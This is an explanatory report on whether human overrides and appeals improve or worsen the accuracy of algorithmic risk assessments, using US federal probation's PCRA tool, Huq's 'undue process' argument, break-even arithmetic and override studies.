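# Do extra safeguards make algorithm-assisted decisions less accurate? The evidence from criminal risk assessment

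## What counts as a safeguard, and how is accuracy measured?

A risk assessment tool is a formula that uses recorded facts to score a person's likelihood of some outcome, such as rearrest. American criminal justice agencies have used such formulas since at least 1923, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts in *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018), and officials now consult them at most stages of a criminal case. Usually someone can review the result and change it, and some laws and proposals would make that human check a right. Supporters expect the check to catch the formula's mistakes. Critics reply that reviewers also make mistakes, perhaps more than they correct, so that decisions become less accurate overall. Both claims depend on the kind of check and on what counts as a mistake.

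In a hypothetical case, a man leaves federal prison after a drug sentence and reports to a probation officer. She fills in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), the tool that US federal probation officers use to set supervision levels, and he scores 4 points, which is low risk. But she has read his file and thinks the score understates the risk he poses when he drinks. She writes down her reasons, her supervising officer approves them, and the man's supervision level rises to high.

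### What the risk level changes

The man is on supervised release, which is supervision in the community after a prison term. Probation is also supervision, but without a prison sentence first. According to U.S. Courts' *Post-Conviction Supervision*, 119,532 people were under federal supervision on 30 September 2025, 90 percent of them on supervised release and 9 percent on probation. The standard conditions that U.S. Courts lists for both include committing no new crime, possessing no illegal drugs and taking a drug test within 15 days of release and at least two more later. If someone breaks a condition, a court can revoke their supervision and can send them to prison. Of the 17,896 revocations in the year to September 2025, 67 percent were for technical violations, which are breaches other than new offences.

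The risk level governs how closely an officer watches someone. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) measured this across 58,524 assessments from 2012 and 2013. Officers made 1.1 contacts a month for low-risk people whose level nobody had changed, and 3.3 for high-risk people. They made 3.1 for people who, like the man in the example, scored low but were moved to high. Contacts include meetings at the office or at home and "collateral" contacts with employers, relatives, treatment providers or the police. There were 0.3 collateral contacts a month for the unchanged low-risk group and 1.4 for people moved from low to high.

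Treatment changes as well. About 10 percent of low-risk people who stayed at that level received drug, mental health or sex-offence treatment under a probation office contract, compared with 55 percent of low-risk people whom officers moved to another level. Sex-offence cases account for much of the gap. Among people moved because of an officer's own judgment of the individual, as in the example, 23 percent received such treatment.

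It isn't obvious whether this is good or bad for the man. He may get help he needs, but his officer also has about three times as many chances to notice a missed appointment. The hours spent on him also leave the officer less time for other people. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Low/Moderate Risk Policy Change White Paper* (2023) argues that supervising low-risk people lightly lets officers spend more time on the people who pose the greatest danger.

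### How fifteen factors become a level

The PCRA score comes from 15 factors. Six cover criminal history (such as the number of past arrests, any past violence, and age), three cover education and work, two cover drugs and alcohol, and three cover family and friends. The last is the person's attitude towards supervision and change. The points add up to a total between 0 and 18, and fixed cut-offs sort the totals into four levels. The contact and arrest figures below come from Cohen and colleagues and are for people whose level no officer changed.

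| Risk level | PCRA points | Contacts per month | New arrest within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–5 | 1.1 | 4% |
| Low/moderate | 6–9 | 1.7 | 11% |
| Moderate | 10–12 | 2.5 | 21% |
| High | 13 or more | 3.3 | 32% |

Officers score the factors themselves, using official records, what the person tells them and their own professional judgment. So the officer in the example had already put some of her opinion of the man into the 4 points before she overrode them. The Administrative Office requires 16 hours of training and yearly recertification to keep the scoring consistent.

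The tool is still in use, and U.S. Courts' *Post Conviction Risk Assessment* describes its purpose as letting officers focus on the people at greatest risk of failing on supervision and committing new crimes. In 2017 the Administrative Office added a violence assessment and began sorting people into five colour bands, from blue to red. The main federal studies of overrides use data from before that change, so the four levels in the table are the relevant ones here.

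### Four kinds of safeguard

In this report, a safeguard is any step added to a decision process to protect the person affected. Four kinds recur in arguments about algorithms, and they differ in who initiates them and which people they cover.

- Sign-off in every case. A human has to approve each result before it takes effect. The procedure itself triggers the check, and it reaches everyone.
- Override by an official. The official replaces the tool's level or recommendation with another. It reaches only the people whom the official picks out.
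- Review at the affected person's request. Someone who objects to a decision asks a human with authority to reconsider it. This reaches people who know about the decision, dislike it and manage to ask.
- Opting out. The person declines the algorithm in advance, and a human decides without it. This reaches whoever makes that choice.

These safeguards affect accuracy differently because each sends different cases to a human. Few people will appeal a low risk level, so review on request mostly catches errors where the level is too high. An officer with the power to override can correct levels that are too high or too low. A human who must sign off on every result can correct any error, but can also change any correct result to a wrong one. Opting out removes the score, so accuracy depends on how well the human decides alone.

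Federal officers can make two kinds of override. Judiciary policy allows a policy override for four groups: people convicted of sex offences, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. Any other override is discretionary, based on the officer's own judgment of the case, and needs a full written justification. A supervising officer must approve both kinds of override but does not sign off on the original score.

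The override also fits the definition of a safeguard awkwardly. The man in the example never asked for a second look, and it left him worse off if he wanted to be left alone. An upward override protects the public, if anyone, although the rationale Cohen and colleagues report, that a score cannot always capture what is unique about an individual, sounds like protection for the individual. Someone else would have started an appeal, and it would probably have pushed in a different direction, so we should be cautious about treating evidence on overrides as evidence on appeals.

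### Ten people and five measures

Suppose ten people leave prison with PCRA scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11 and 14. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only two risk levels, low (up to 9 points) and high (10 or more). Over the next year, police arrest two of the ten, those who scored 5 and 14.

The person with 11 points is a false positive, classed as high risk but not arrested again. The person with 5 points is a false negative, classed as low risk and then arrested. The tool classified the other eight correctly, so its aggregate accuracy, meaning how often decisions are right across everyone they apply to, is 80 percent. Someone who ignored the scores and called all ten people low risk would also have been right eight times, because high accuracy is easy to reach when most people are not going to be arrested.

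Researchers therefore tend to prefer a measure of ranking, the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest ranked above a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In this example, two people had new arrests and eight did not, which makes 16 pairs. The arrested person with 14 points outranks all eight, and the one with 5 points outranks four, so the AUC is 12 out of 16, or 0.75. Ranking people by level instead of by score turns many pairs into ties and lowers the AUC to 11 out of 16, or 0.69.

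The real PCRA does about as well as the toy one. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.78 when it was new. Lloyd, Stone and Coulter, writing in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Probation* (2024), cite 0.73 for any new arrest within a year and 0.76 for violent reoffending. They also warn that the AUC shrinks when everyone in the sample has a similar score. A low AUC among high-risk people alone therefore does not show that the tool has got worse.

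Ranking people correctly is still not the same as stating their risk correctly. A tool is calibrated if the likelihoods it gives match what happens: among people given a 40 percent chance of a new arrest, about 40 percent have one. A tool that doubled everyone's stated risk from 10 to 20 percent, or from 30 to 60, would keep its AUC and lose its calibration. For the PCRA the question is whether the arrest rate attached to each level holds for the people placed there. Moving someone from low to high amounts to saying that he belongs with a group of whom 32 percent have a new arrest within a year, where the tool had put him with a group of whom 4 percent do. (Officers changed the level of about 9 percent of people in the 2016 study, nearly always upwards, and those moved up had new arrests at about their original level's rate.)

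### When the measures disagree

Suppose an officer then reviews the ten people. She worries about three at the low level, with 5, 6 and 8 points, and moves them to the high level. She is right about the person with 5 points and wrong about the other two.

| | Tool's levels | After the officer's changes |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 1 | 3 |
| False negatives | 1 | 0 |
| Aggregate accuracy | 80% | 70% |
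| AUC of the levels | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| New arrests at the high level | 1 of 2 | 2 of 5 |
| New arrests at the low level | 1 of 8 | 0 of 5 |

Whether she made the decisions worse depends on the measure, and calculation alone can't determine which measure is the right one. Aggregate accuracy fell, because she removed one error and added two. AUC rose a good deal, because both people with new arrests are now at the top level and most of the others are still below it. If the high level used to mean an even chance of arrest, it now overstates the risk of the people in it.

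Aggregate accuracy treats one needless "high" as exactly as bad as one missed arrest. That is a value judgment, and a different one can reverse the result. If a missed arrest is as bad as *w* needless highs, the tool's errors add up to *w* + 1 and the officer's to 3, so her changes are an improvement whenever *w* is more than 2. Someone thinking of a future victim might set *w* at ten, while someone who thinks the state should not impose closer supervision on a person who would have stayed out of trouble might set it below one. The right weight also depends on the harm involved. Two extra visits a month are a lighter burden than a spell in jail, so a weight that suits probation may not suit a decision about detention.

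Counting right and wrong answers is also difficult because the PCRA does not give yes-or-no answers. A "high" rating predicts only that people at that level will have more arrests as a group than people at the other levels. That prediction was correct, but in the 2016 figures 68 percent of people at the high level had no new arrest within 12 months. A strict count would treat all of them as false positives, although the rating did not predict that each of them would be arrested. Studies of overrides mostly avoid this problem by comparing rates and rankings. For instance, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) compared the AUC of the original levels with the AUC of the adjusted ones, using new arrests within 24 months.

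Error rates can also mislead in comparisons between groups. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), argued that if a score means the same thing in two groups with different arrest rates, their rates of false positives or false negatives must differ. Lowenkamp developed the PCRA and so has a stake in this dispute, but the arithmetic holds. Scaling the ten people up to 100 gives 20 at high, half of whom have new arrests, and 80 at low, one in eight of whom do. Of the 80 people without a new arrest, the tool had put 10 at high, or 12.5 percent. Suppose the levels mean the same in a second group of 100, but 60 people are at high and 40 at low. Now 65 people have no new arrest, and 30 of them were at high, or 46 percent. The tool is equally calibrated for both groups, but people without a new arrest are almost four times as likely to have been put at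 high in the second group.

All of these measures also use arrests to stand for crime. The Administrative Office counts arrests partly because arrest records are more complete than conviction records. But whether someone is arrested depends on the police as well as on the person. Dressel and Farid, to whom Holsinger and colleagues were responding, pointed out that black people in the United States are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. So a tool or an officer could get better at predicting arrests without getting better at predicting crime.

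### One person's prediction

If nobody overrode the score of the man with 4 points and police arrested him six months later, he would count as a false negative. His arrest would still be consistent with the tool's prediction for the low-level group, in which about 4 in every 100 people had a new arrest within a year. The designers of the Risk Prediction Index, an earlier federal tool with scores from 0 to 9, explained this to officers with a similar example, which the Administrative Office reproduces. About 40 percent of people with a score of 4 on that index would reoffend, but the score could not show which ones.

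A prediction can turn out right or wrong however carefully it was made. If the man's file had included an arrest of somebody else with the same name, his score would have been based on a mistake, whatever he did afterwards. A reviewer can find that kind of error on the day of the decision, but neither the reviewer nor the tool could have determined whether the man would be one of the 4 in 100.

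## Why might extra process make decisions less accurate overall?

When someone claims a constitutional right to an extra safeguard, US courts consider how many mistakes the safeguard would be likely to prevent. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and a strained back. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it thought his disability had ended. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. The agency didn't change its view, and his payments stopped. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but a decision would have taken more than a year, so he sued for the right to a hearing beforehand.

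The Court weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk that the existing procedures will take it away by mistake, and the "probable value, if any" of more safeguards
- the government's interest, including money and staff time

Eldridge lost. The justices expected a hearing to add little, because these decisions rested mostly on written medical reports. They also held that due process rules should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so a procedure can be lawful even if it leads to the wrong decision in a particular case. Justice Brennan dissented, pointing out that the loss of benefits had led to foreclosure on the family home and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

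Both sides argued about how often reviewers reversed the agency. Reviewers reversed 58.6 percent of the decisions that people appealed after the agency had reconsidered them. Reversals at all stages came to 12.2 percent of all denials, or 3.3 percent without those made at reconsideration. The Court gave these figures limited weight. People could submit new evidence on appeal, and 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases included a fresh medical examination, so a reversal did not prove that the agency had misjudged the evidence it had. Reversal rates also don't measure how often the second decision was right.

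The words "if any" allow for a safeguard with no value. The value could also be negative, because reviewers make mistakes too. There would then be little left to balance, since the safeguard would make decisions less accurate even if it were free.

### Huq's argument

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there is a real danger of extra process making algorithm-assisted decisions less accurate overall. He uses "human decision" to mean one in which a person steps in after the tool has classified someone, since people are always involved earlier, in designing and training the tool.

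He starts from accuracy across the whole population. US courts have not recognised a personal right to a true result, even in criminal cases. They ask whether a process keeps the risk of error acceptably low over many cases, and the "reasonable doubt" standard itself accepts that some convictions will be wrong. On that view, a right to a human decision would need humans to be more accurate overall. Huq thinks they usually aren't, at least on tasks that both can do. One study he cites, of arraignments for domestic violence, estimated that using a tool's forecasts could halve the rate of repeat offending among released defendants, from 20 to 10 percent. (He notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence at the individual level.)

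A supporter of human review could reply that the human would come after the tool, not replace it, and would catch what it missed. Huq takes this seriously and gives an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

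Huq answers that Taylor's case shows only the errors that review removes. A reviewer won't spot every mistake and will sometimes change a correct result, so there is a "real possibility" that review increases the total number of errors. He calls this "undue process", a term from the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who raised the idea that the Constitution might set a maximum amount of process as well as a minimum.

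He puts it more strongly in an essay for the magazine Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, where he writes that adding human review to even a simple tool "tends to generate more, not fewer, mistakes", although he allows that individual appeals might reduce errors. A related article, *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, argues that individual lawsuits are poorly suited to addressing harms that come from the design of a whole system.

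The claim about what review "tends" to do depends on evidence. In the 2020 article, Huq relies on five sources:

- Guay and Parent (2018), who studied probation officers' overrides of a tool called the LS/CMI and found that the overrides lowered accuracy.
- The 2016 study of federal probation officers by Cohen and colleagues, which he reads as reaching a similar finding about the PCRA.
- Goel and colleagues (2018), who state that professional overrides make predictions of reoffending less accurate.
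- Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2005), whose meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) found that formulas were the most accurate way of predicting reoffending by people convicted of sex offences.
- Federal sentencing after *United States v. Booker*, the 2005 case in which the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory. Differences between judges grew afterwards, in some places almost doubling, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

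This evidence is narrower than Huq's conclusion that human review seems generally to increase net error rates "across many different contexts". Both individual override studies are about probation officers. As Huq describes it, the meta-analysis ranks methods of prediction, not the effect of having a person revise a formula's answer. The sentencing example isn't about accuracy in the same sense, because a sentence can't turn out to be true or false the way a prediction can. More disagreement between judges means more error only if we already know what the right sentence was. Huq concedes in a footnote that disparity alone does not show a flaw, though he thinks the racial disparities need justifying.

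None of the five is about appeals by the people affected, so this evidence can make the argument plausible for appeals but can't settle it.

### The break-even point

The possibility itself is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a share *e* of the decisions under review are wrong. The reviewer corrects a wrong decision with probability *c* and spoils a right one with probability *s*. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

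*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

which is the errors she missed plus the errors she created. Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or

*c*/*s* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

If 20 percent of decisions are wrong, right decisions outnumber wrong ones four to one, so a reviewer reduces errors only if she is more than four times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. Suppose she corrects half of the wrong decisions and reverses 15 percent of the right ones, which makes her just over three times as likely to change a wrong one. In 100 cases, she fixes 10 of the 20 errors but adds 12 new ones, so the error rate rises from 20 percent to 22 percent.

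The requirement gets harder to meet as the tool gets better, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to spoil.

| Share of reviewed decisions that are wrong | *c* must be more than this many times *s* |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 33% | 2 |
| 50% | 1 |

Huq's argument is therefore strongest against reviewing a good tool and very weak against reviewing a terrible one. Huq's essay reports that Michigan's system for flagging unemployment fraud was wrong 85 percent of the time, and an audit that Gilman cites in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* put the figure at 93 percent. If a tool is wrong 85 percent of the time, even a reviewer who is five times as likely to spoil a right decision as to correct a wrong one will reduce the errors. *System Errors and Due Process* (2025), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors,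 describes a Minnesota lawsuit that alleges a 90 percent error rate in a tool for deciding on care for elderly patients. If that allegation is true, almost any review would make the decisions more accurate.

With only two possible answers, every change is either a correction or a new mistake, so review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the changes are right. The reviewer in the example made 22 changes and only 10 (45 percent) were right, so review added two errors. Readers of override studies can therefore judge whether overrides reduced errors by looking only at the changed cases, because review has no effect on errors in the others.

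It also shows why a reversal rate is a poor measure of whether review improves accuracy. A critic of the tool might cite her 22 percent reversal rate as proof that the tool needs checking, although the decisions were more accurate before she reviewed them. Someone who changed one decision in ten at random would have *c* and *s* both equal to 10 percent and would raise the error rate from 20 to 26 percent. Someone who approved everything would leave it at 20 percent, which would waste money but not reduce accuracy.

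The effect of review depends on the tool's error rate among the cases that reach the reviewer, which may be very different from its overall error rate. A tool that is wrong 10 percent of the time might be wrong in half of the cases where the file contains contradictory records. If the reviewer sees only those cases, she improves accuracy as long as she is more likely to change wrong decisions than right ones. A reviewer who improves accuracy on a well-chosen tenth of cases could still reduce it if she had to sign off on every case.

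All of this counts every error equally. To drop that assumption, let a missed arrest again be as bad as *w* needless "high" ratings, and consider an officer who moves people from low to high. Each person she moves who goes on to have a new arrest is a gain of *w*, and each one who doesn't is a loss of 1. If a share *p* of them have a new arrest, the moves do more good than harm when *pw* is greater than 1 − *p*, or

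*p* > 1/(1 + *w*).

If the two errors are equally bad, an officer who moves people up does more good than harm only if more than half of them have a new arrest. That share falls to a third if a missed arrest is twice as bad as a needless "high", and to a tenth if it is nine times as bad. Among people in the federal low-risk group whose level nobody changed, about 4 percent had a new arrest within a year. Moving people like that up at random would do more good than harm only if a missed arrest were more than about 24 times as bad as a needless "high".

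Of the people the PCRA itself rated high risk, 32 percent had a new arrest, so even that label is justified only if *w* is above about 2. Anyone who uses a weight of 1 to criticise officers would therefore have to criticise the tool as well.

### When only one side appeals

Limiting the right to appeal to people who lose by a decision would protect only some correct results. Nobody would review the cases of Taylor's neighbours who got their housing, so their correct results would stand. But some people who lose by a decision have also been classified correctly, and their appeals could overturn those results.

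In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, a tool rates 300 as high risk, including 100 false positives, and 700 as low risk, including 100 false negatives. Only people rated high risk appeal, and they include 60 of the 100 rated wrongly and 100 of the 200 rated correctly. The reviewer can partly tell the two groups apart, and grants 60 percent of the appeals from people rated wrongly and 40 percent of the appeals from people rated correctly. As a result, 36 people lose an incorrect high-risk label and 40 lose a correct one.

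| | Before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 100 | 64 |
| False negatives | 100 | 140 |
| Total errors | 200 | 204 |
| Aggregate accuracy | 80% | 79.6% |

Total errors rose even though people with a wrong label were more likely to appeal and more likely to win. They made only 60 of the 160 appeals, or 37.5 percent, so under the break-even formula *c* had to be more than 1.67 times *s* for errors to fall, and it was 1.5 times. If 90 people with a correct label had appealed instead of 100, total errors would not have changed, and with 80 they would have fallen.

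Whether these appeals were a mistake depends on how bad a missed arrest is compared with a needless high. If a missed arrest is *w* times as bad, the harm goes from 100*w* + 100 to 140*w* + 64, which is an improvement when *w* is below 0.9. If the high level means jail and you think jailing someone needlessly is twice as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested, *w* is 0.5 and the harm falls from 150 to 134. If you think a missed arrest is twice as bad, *w* is 2 and the harm rises from 300 to 344.

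Counting total errors does not fit the wording of *Mathews* well. Its second factor is the risk of an *erroneous deprivation*, meaning that the government wrongly takes something away from the person. If people labeled "high" lose their liberty, the appeals reduced wrongful deprivations by 36 percent, so they have clear value under that factor. The 40 new false negatives would count separately, under the government's interest. Huq finds an increase in errors only by adding the two kinds together, so a lawyer could accept his arithmetic and still argue that the safeguard served the purpose of due process.

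Huq replies that wrongly granted appeals have victims too. In a bail case the result may be a serious violent crime, and in a welfare case the money could have gone to somebody in need. The U.S. Supreme Court similarly observed in Eldridge's case that protecting people who are probably ineligible may leave less for the deserving, because welfare budgets are limited. These are good reasons to count both kinds of error, but they don't establish how much weight each should get.

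He also considers letting only people just above the cut-off appeal. Under the PCRA, for example, someone with 13 points might be able to appeal the high level, while someone with 17 could not. He objects that this still assumes the reviewer corrects mistakes without making any. That objection seems too general to me, because a tool is probably wrong more often near the cut-off, and a higher error rate lowers the standard the reviewer has to meet. Whether the standard falls far enough will vary from one tool to another.

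He also objects that review may be pointless where the law fixes in advance which facts count. If eligibility depends on a closed list, a fact that is not on the list can't change the answer. This objection applies to people who want to raise something unexpected, but not to Taylor, whose problem was that the system had the facts wrong.

### Who appeals

Appeals can also spread the remaining errors unevenly. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. He uses the economic term "separating" equilibrium for a situation where people with good and bad cases behave differently, so the reviewer can learn something from the fact that a person appealed. In a "pooling" equilibrium, both groups appeal, and the reviewer has to tell them apart, often using information that only the appellant has and may have reason to distort.

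Suppose that half of the 100 wrongly classed people in the example are well off and half are poor, and that 45 of the well-off people appeal but only 15 of the poor. The reviewer grants 60 percent of appeals from each group. That corrects 27 errors among the well off and 9 among the poor, leaving 23 and 41. Both groups now face fewer errors, but the system has become much less equal without anyone making a biased decision.

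The Psyche essay applies this to school grades. Some 175,000 students were due to take International Baccalaureate exams in 2020, but the organization replaced the exams with predicted grades because of the pandemic. Huq argues that if each student could have appealed, richer families would probably have done so more often, including some whose children had rightly received low grades. Appeals would also not have corrected grades that were too high.

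Many errors never reach a reviewer. In the 1,000-person example, 40 of the people wrongly classed as high-risk didn't appeal and the 100 wrongly classed as low-risk had no reason to, so no one reviewed 140 of the 200 errors. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, similarly observed of US disability benefits that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food aid, draws on his observation.

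But counting one case at a time can understate what an appeal achieves. Suppose that 50 of the 100 false positives come from a single fault, such as software that attaches arrests to anyone with the same name. If one appeal exposes the fault and the agency repairs it, 50 errors disappear, far more than the net increase of four. One appeal is less likely to prevent many errors when people make the original decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that correcting one decision by one biased adjudicator among thousands does little to improve the system, and probably little to improve that adjudicator's later decisions.

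*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) raised this difficulty with the *Mathews* test long before Huq did. Working out how a computer system reaches its results is expensive, but the expense comes only once and benefits every later decision that the system would have got wrong. The test undercounts that benefit because it weighs costs and benefits within a single dispute. Citron also warned that hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is infallible. If they do, *c* and *s* are both close to zero, and even an appeal that should have exposed the fault fails. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to diagnose a faulty system, but he would rather test the system directly.

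### Formulas against unaided judgment

One reason to expect reviewers to do badly is that skilled professionals tend to forecast less accurately than statistical methods. Huq's essay credits this finding to Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist who published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the two. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, the forecasts ranged from academic performance to parole violations, and the statistical methods consistently did better. Many clinical psychologists reacted with hostility and disbelief.

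"Clinical" and "statistical" refer to how someone combines information, not to where it came from. Grove and Meehl describe the statistical method as using an equation, graph or actuarial table to arrive at a probability, and the clinical method as reaching an impressionistic conclusion "in the head". An equation can include a psychologist's rating of how hostile a patient seems, just as the PCRA score includes officers' judgments.

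Formulas do well partly because people are often good at noticing relevant information but worse at combining many pieces of it. A formula gives the same answer every time the facts are the same, and its designers can set the weights using the outcomes of thousands of earlier cases. A probation officer may give an old arrest more weight on one day than on another, and she may never learn what happened to most of the people she assessed.

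*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis of this research, covering studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than the clinicians. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. The clinicians did better in no more than 5 percent of 136 studies, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In around half of the studies, or somewhat more, there was no substantial difference. The formulas' advantage is therefore consistent in direction but usually modest, and where the two do equally well, the case for the formula is mostly that it is cheaper and more uniform.

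Meehl thought that people should sometimes overrule the formula. In his best-known example, which the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* retells, a formula gives a man a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema. But someone who knows that he has just broken his leg can safely predict that he will stay at home. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

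The example works because the fact is certain, the formula doesn't already use it, and its effect on the outcome is large and obvious. In a 1957 paper, Meehl advised overruling a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. Most reasons for an override are less clear than that. The officer who worried about the man's drinking, for example, may have counted the same fact twice, because the PCRA already covers alcohol. Discovering that an arrest in the man's file belonged to someone else would be closer to a broken leg.

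### Judgment added to a formula

Meehl's 1954 comparison and the later meta-analysis support the claim that formulas usually predict at least as well as people working without them. The claim about safeguards is that a person who sees the formula's answer, and may change it, makes it worse. Huq's essay cites Meehl for what happens after "appending human review", but the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

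Suppose that a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases and a reviewer working alone would be right in 70. If she ignores the tool and decides every case herself, errors rise from 20 to 30. The comparison of formulas and people covers this situation. If she instead accepts the tool's answer except in four cases where she has found something like a broken leg, and she is right about three of them, she removes three errors and adds one, leaving 18. She improves on the tool's results despite being a worse forecaster overall, because only her accuracy on the cases she changes matters. But if she changes 20 cases and the tool was wrong in only eight of them, she removes eight errors and adds 12, leaving 24.

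So a reviewer's skill at forecasting matters less than her restraint and her ability to recognize when she has information that the tool lacks. There is reason for pessimism about both. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the research in *Science* in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a statistical prediction seem to find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong changes than right ones. They thought that clinicians who override less often might gain an advantage, but said that nobody had studied this adequately.

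More recently, *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024) tested how well a statistical model and patients' own therapists could predict which of about 130 patients in treatment for self-injury would stop injuring themselves. The model was right 67 percent of the time and the therapists 63 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model gave 65 percent, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The sample was too small to rule out a modest gain or loss in accuracy. A statistical model also combined the predictions, so the therapists were not overriding the model.

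In the trial, the therapists' confidence in a prediction had no detectable relation to whether it was right, and their accuracy did not detectably improve as they treated more patients. If feeling sure is unrelated to being right, a rule that lets reviewers step in only when they feel sure would not help. It might be safer to require them to cite a specific, checkable fact that the tool did not use.

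Probation agencies keep the records needed to test the claim about safeguards directly: the tool's original rating for each person, any change an official made to it, and what happened afterward.

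## What happened when US federal probation officers overrode risk scores?

Thomas Cohen, an analyst at the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, has led two studies of these records. In 2016, Cohen and colleagues examined 58,524 first PCRA assessments from August 2012 to December 2013 and counted new arrests over the next 12 months. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues extended the period to July 2017 and followed 259,571 people for 24 months each. Both studies cover all 94 federal districts and exclude arrests for technical violations.

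The two studies are not independent tests. Their periods overlap, so the larger one presumably includes nearly everyone in the smaller one. The 2016 study's three authors and two of the 2020 study's four worked for the Administrative Office, which developed the PCRA. However, both studies include enough of their counts for others to redo the main calculations.

### The rules for overrides

Officers could raise or lower someone's risk level, either on one of the four policy grounds or at their own discretion. A supervising officer had to approve each change, so every override in the two studies should have passed review by a second person.

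The policy also says that overrides should be relatively rare, although Cohen and colleagues mention no official limit. They report that developers of risk assessment tools have suggested overriding at most 10 percent of assessments, and perhaps only 2 or 3 percent. Federal officers overrode 9.4 percent in the 2016 study and 10.6 percent in the 2020 study, both close to the higher suggested limit.

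### Whose level changed

In the 2016 study, officers changed 12.5 percent of the tool's low ratings, 8.4 percent of its moderate ratings and 0.2 percent of its high ratings, which could only go down. The type of conviction made a much bigger difference. Officers overrode the ratings of 77 percent of people convicted of sex offences, 12 percent of those convicted of firearms offences and 5 percent of those convicted of drug offences.

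In the 2020 study, 27,480 people had an override. Officers used the sex-offence policy for 12,321 of them, one of the other three policy grounds for 1,931, and their own discretion for 13,228. They moved about 250 people, less than 1 percent, to a lower risk level. They put 62 percent of the group at the high level.

White people and black people each made up 35 percent of everyone in the 2020 study, but 54 percent of those with an override were white and 25 percent were black. Most of this difference comes from the sex-offence policy, because 68 percent of the people it covered were white. The gap was smaller among people with discretionary overrides, of whom 44 percent were white and 33 percent were black. There is no sign in these figures that officers disproportionately used their discretion to move black people to a higher risk level. But the figures aren't adjusted for differences in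 original risk levels, and people who already had a high rating could not move any higher.

The distinction between policy and discretionary overrides is also less clear than it appears. In 2016, Cohen and colleagues used text-mining software to sort the written justifications for 3,121 overrides that officers had labelled discretionary, and found that 45 percent gave a policy reason, such as a sex offence or serious mental illness. After they moved those cases into the policy categories, discretionary overrides made up about a third of all overrides. The share was almost half in 2020, when the researchers kept the officers' own labels.

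### New arrests followed the original level

If officers had noticed risks that the PCRA missed, the people they moved to a higher risk level should have had more new arrests than other people with the same original level. The 2016 results show almost no difference. The table gives the share of people with a new arrest within 12 months, with the number of people in brackets.

| Tool's level | Not changed | Moved to low/moderate | Moved to moderate | Moved to high |
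|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% (17,881) | 3.6% (928) | 4.8% (358) | 4.2% (1,272) |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% (21,593) | – | 12.6% (787) | 10.8% (1,157) |
| Moderate | 21.0% (10,197) | – | – | 21.0% (907) |
| High | 32.0% (3,350) | – | – | – |

Officers moved 1,272 people from low to high risk, and 4.2 percent of them had a new arrest. That rate is about the same as for low-risk people whose level stayed the same, and far below the 32 percent for people the tool rated high.

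An officer might reply that she was worried about violence, not about shoplifting or a drug arrest. But the pattern for violent offences was the same. Among people moved from low to high, 0.6 percent had a new arrest for a violent offence, exactly the rate for low-risk people whom nobody moved. The rate for people the tool rated high was 8.7 percent. (Closer supervision may itself have changed how many people were arrested, which complicates any claim about causes.)

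Cohen and colleagues did not calculate an AUC in 2016, but their counts can be used to calculate one for the whole system. The AUC of the risk levels falls from 0.70 before overrides to 0.67 afterwards, excluding 12 people in groups too small to be reported. The loss is modest because more than 90 percent of people kept their original level.

The effect on the high level was much larger, with overrides doubling the number of people from about 3,350 to 6,686. Only 11 percent of the people moved in had a new arrest, so the overall rate for the high level fell from 32 percent to about 22 percent. The rate at the moderate level was 20 percent, so an officer could no longer conclude from the high level alone that someone was much more likely to have a new arrest than a person at the moderate level.

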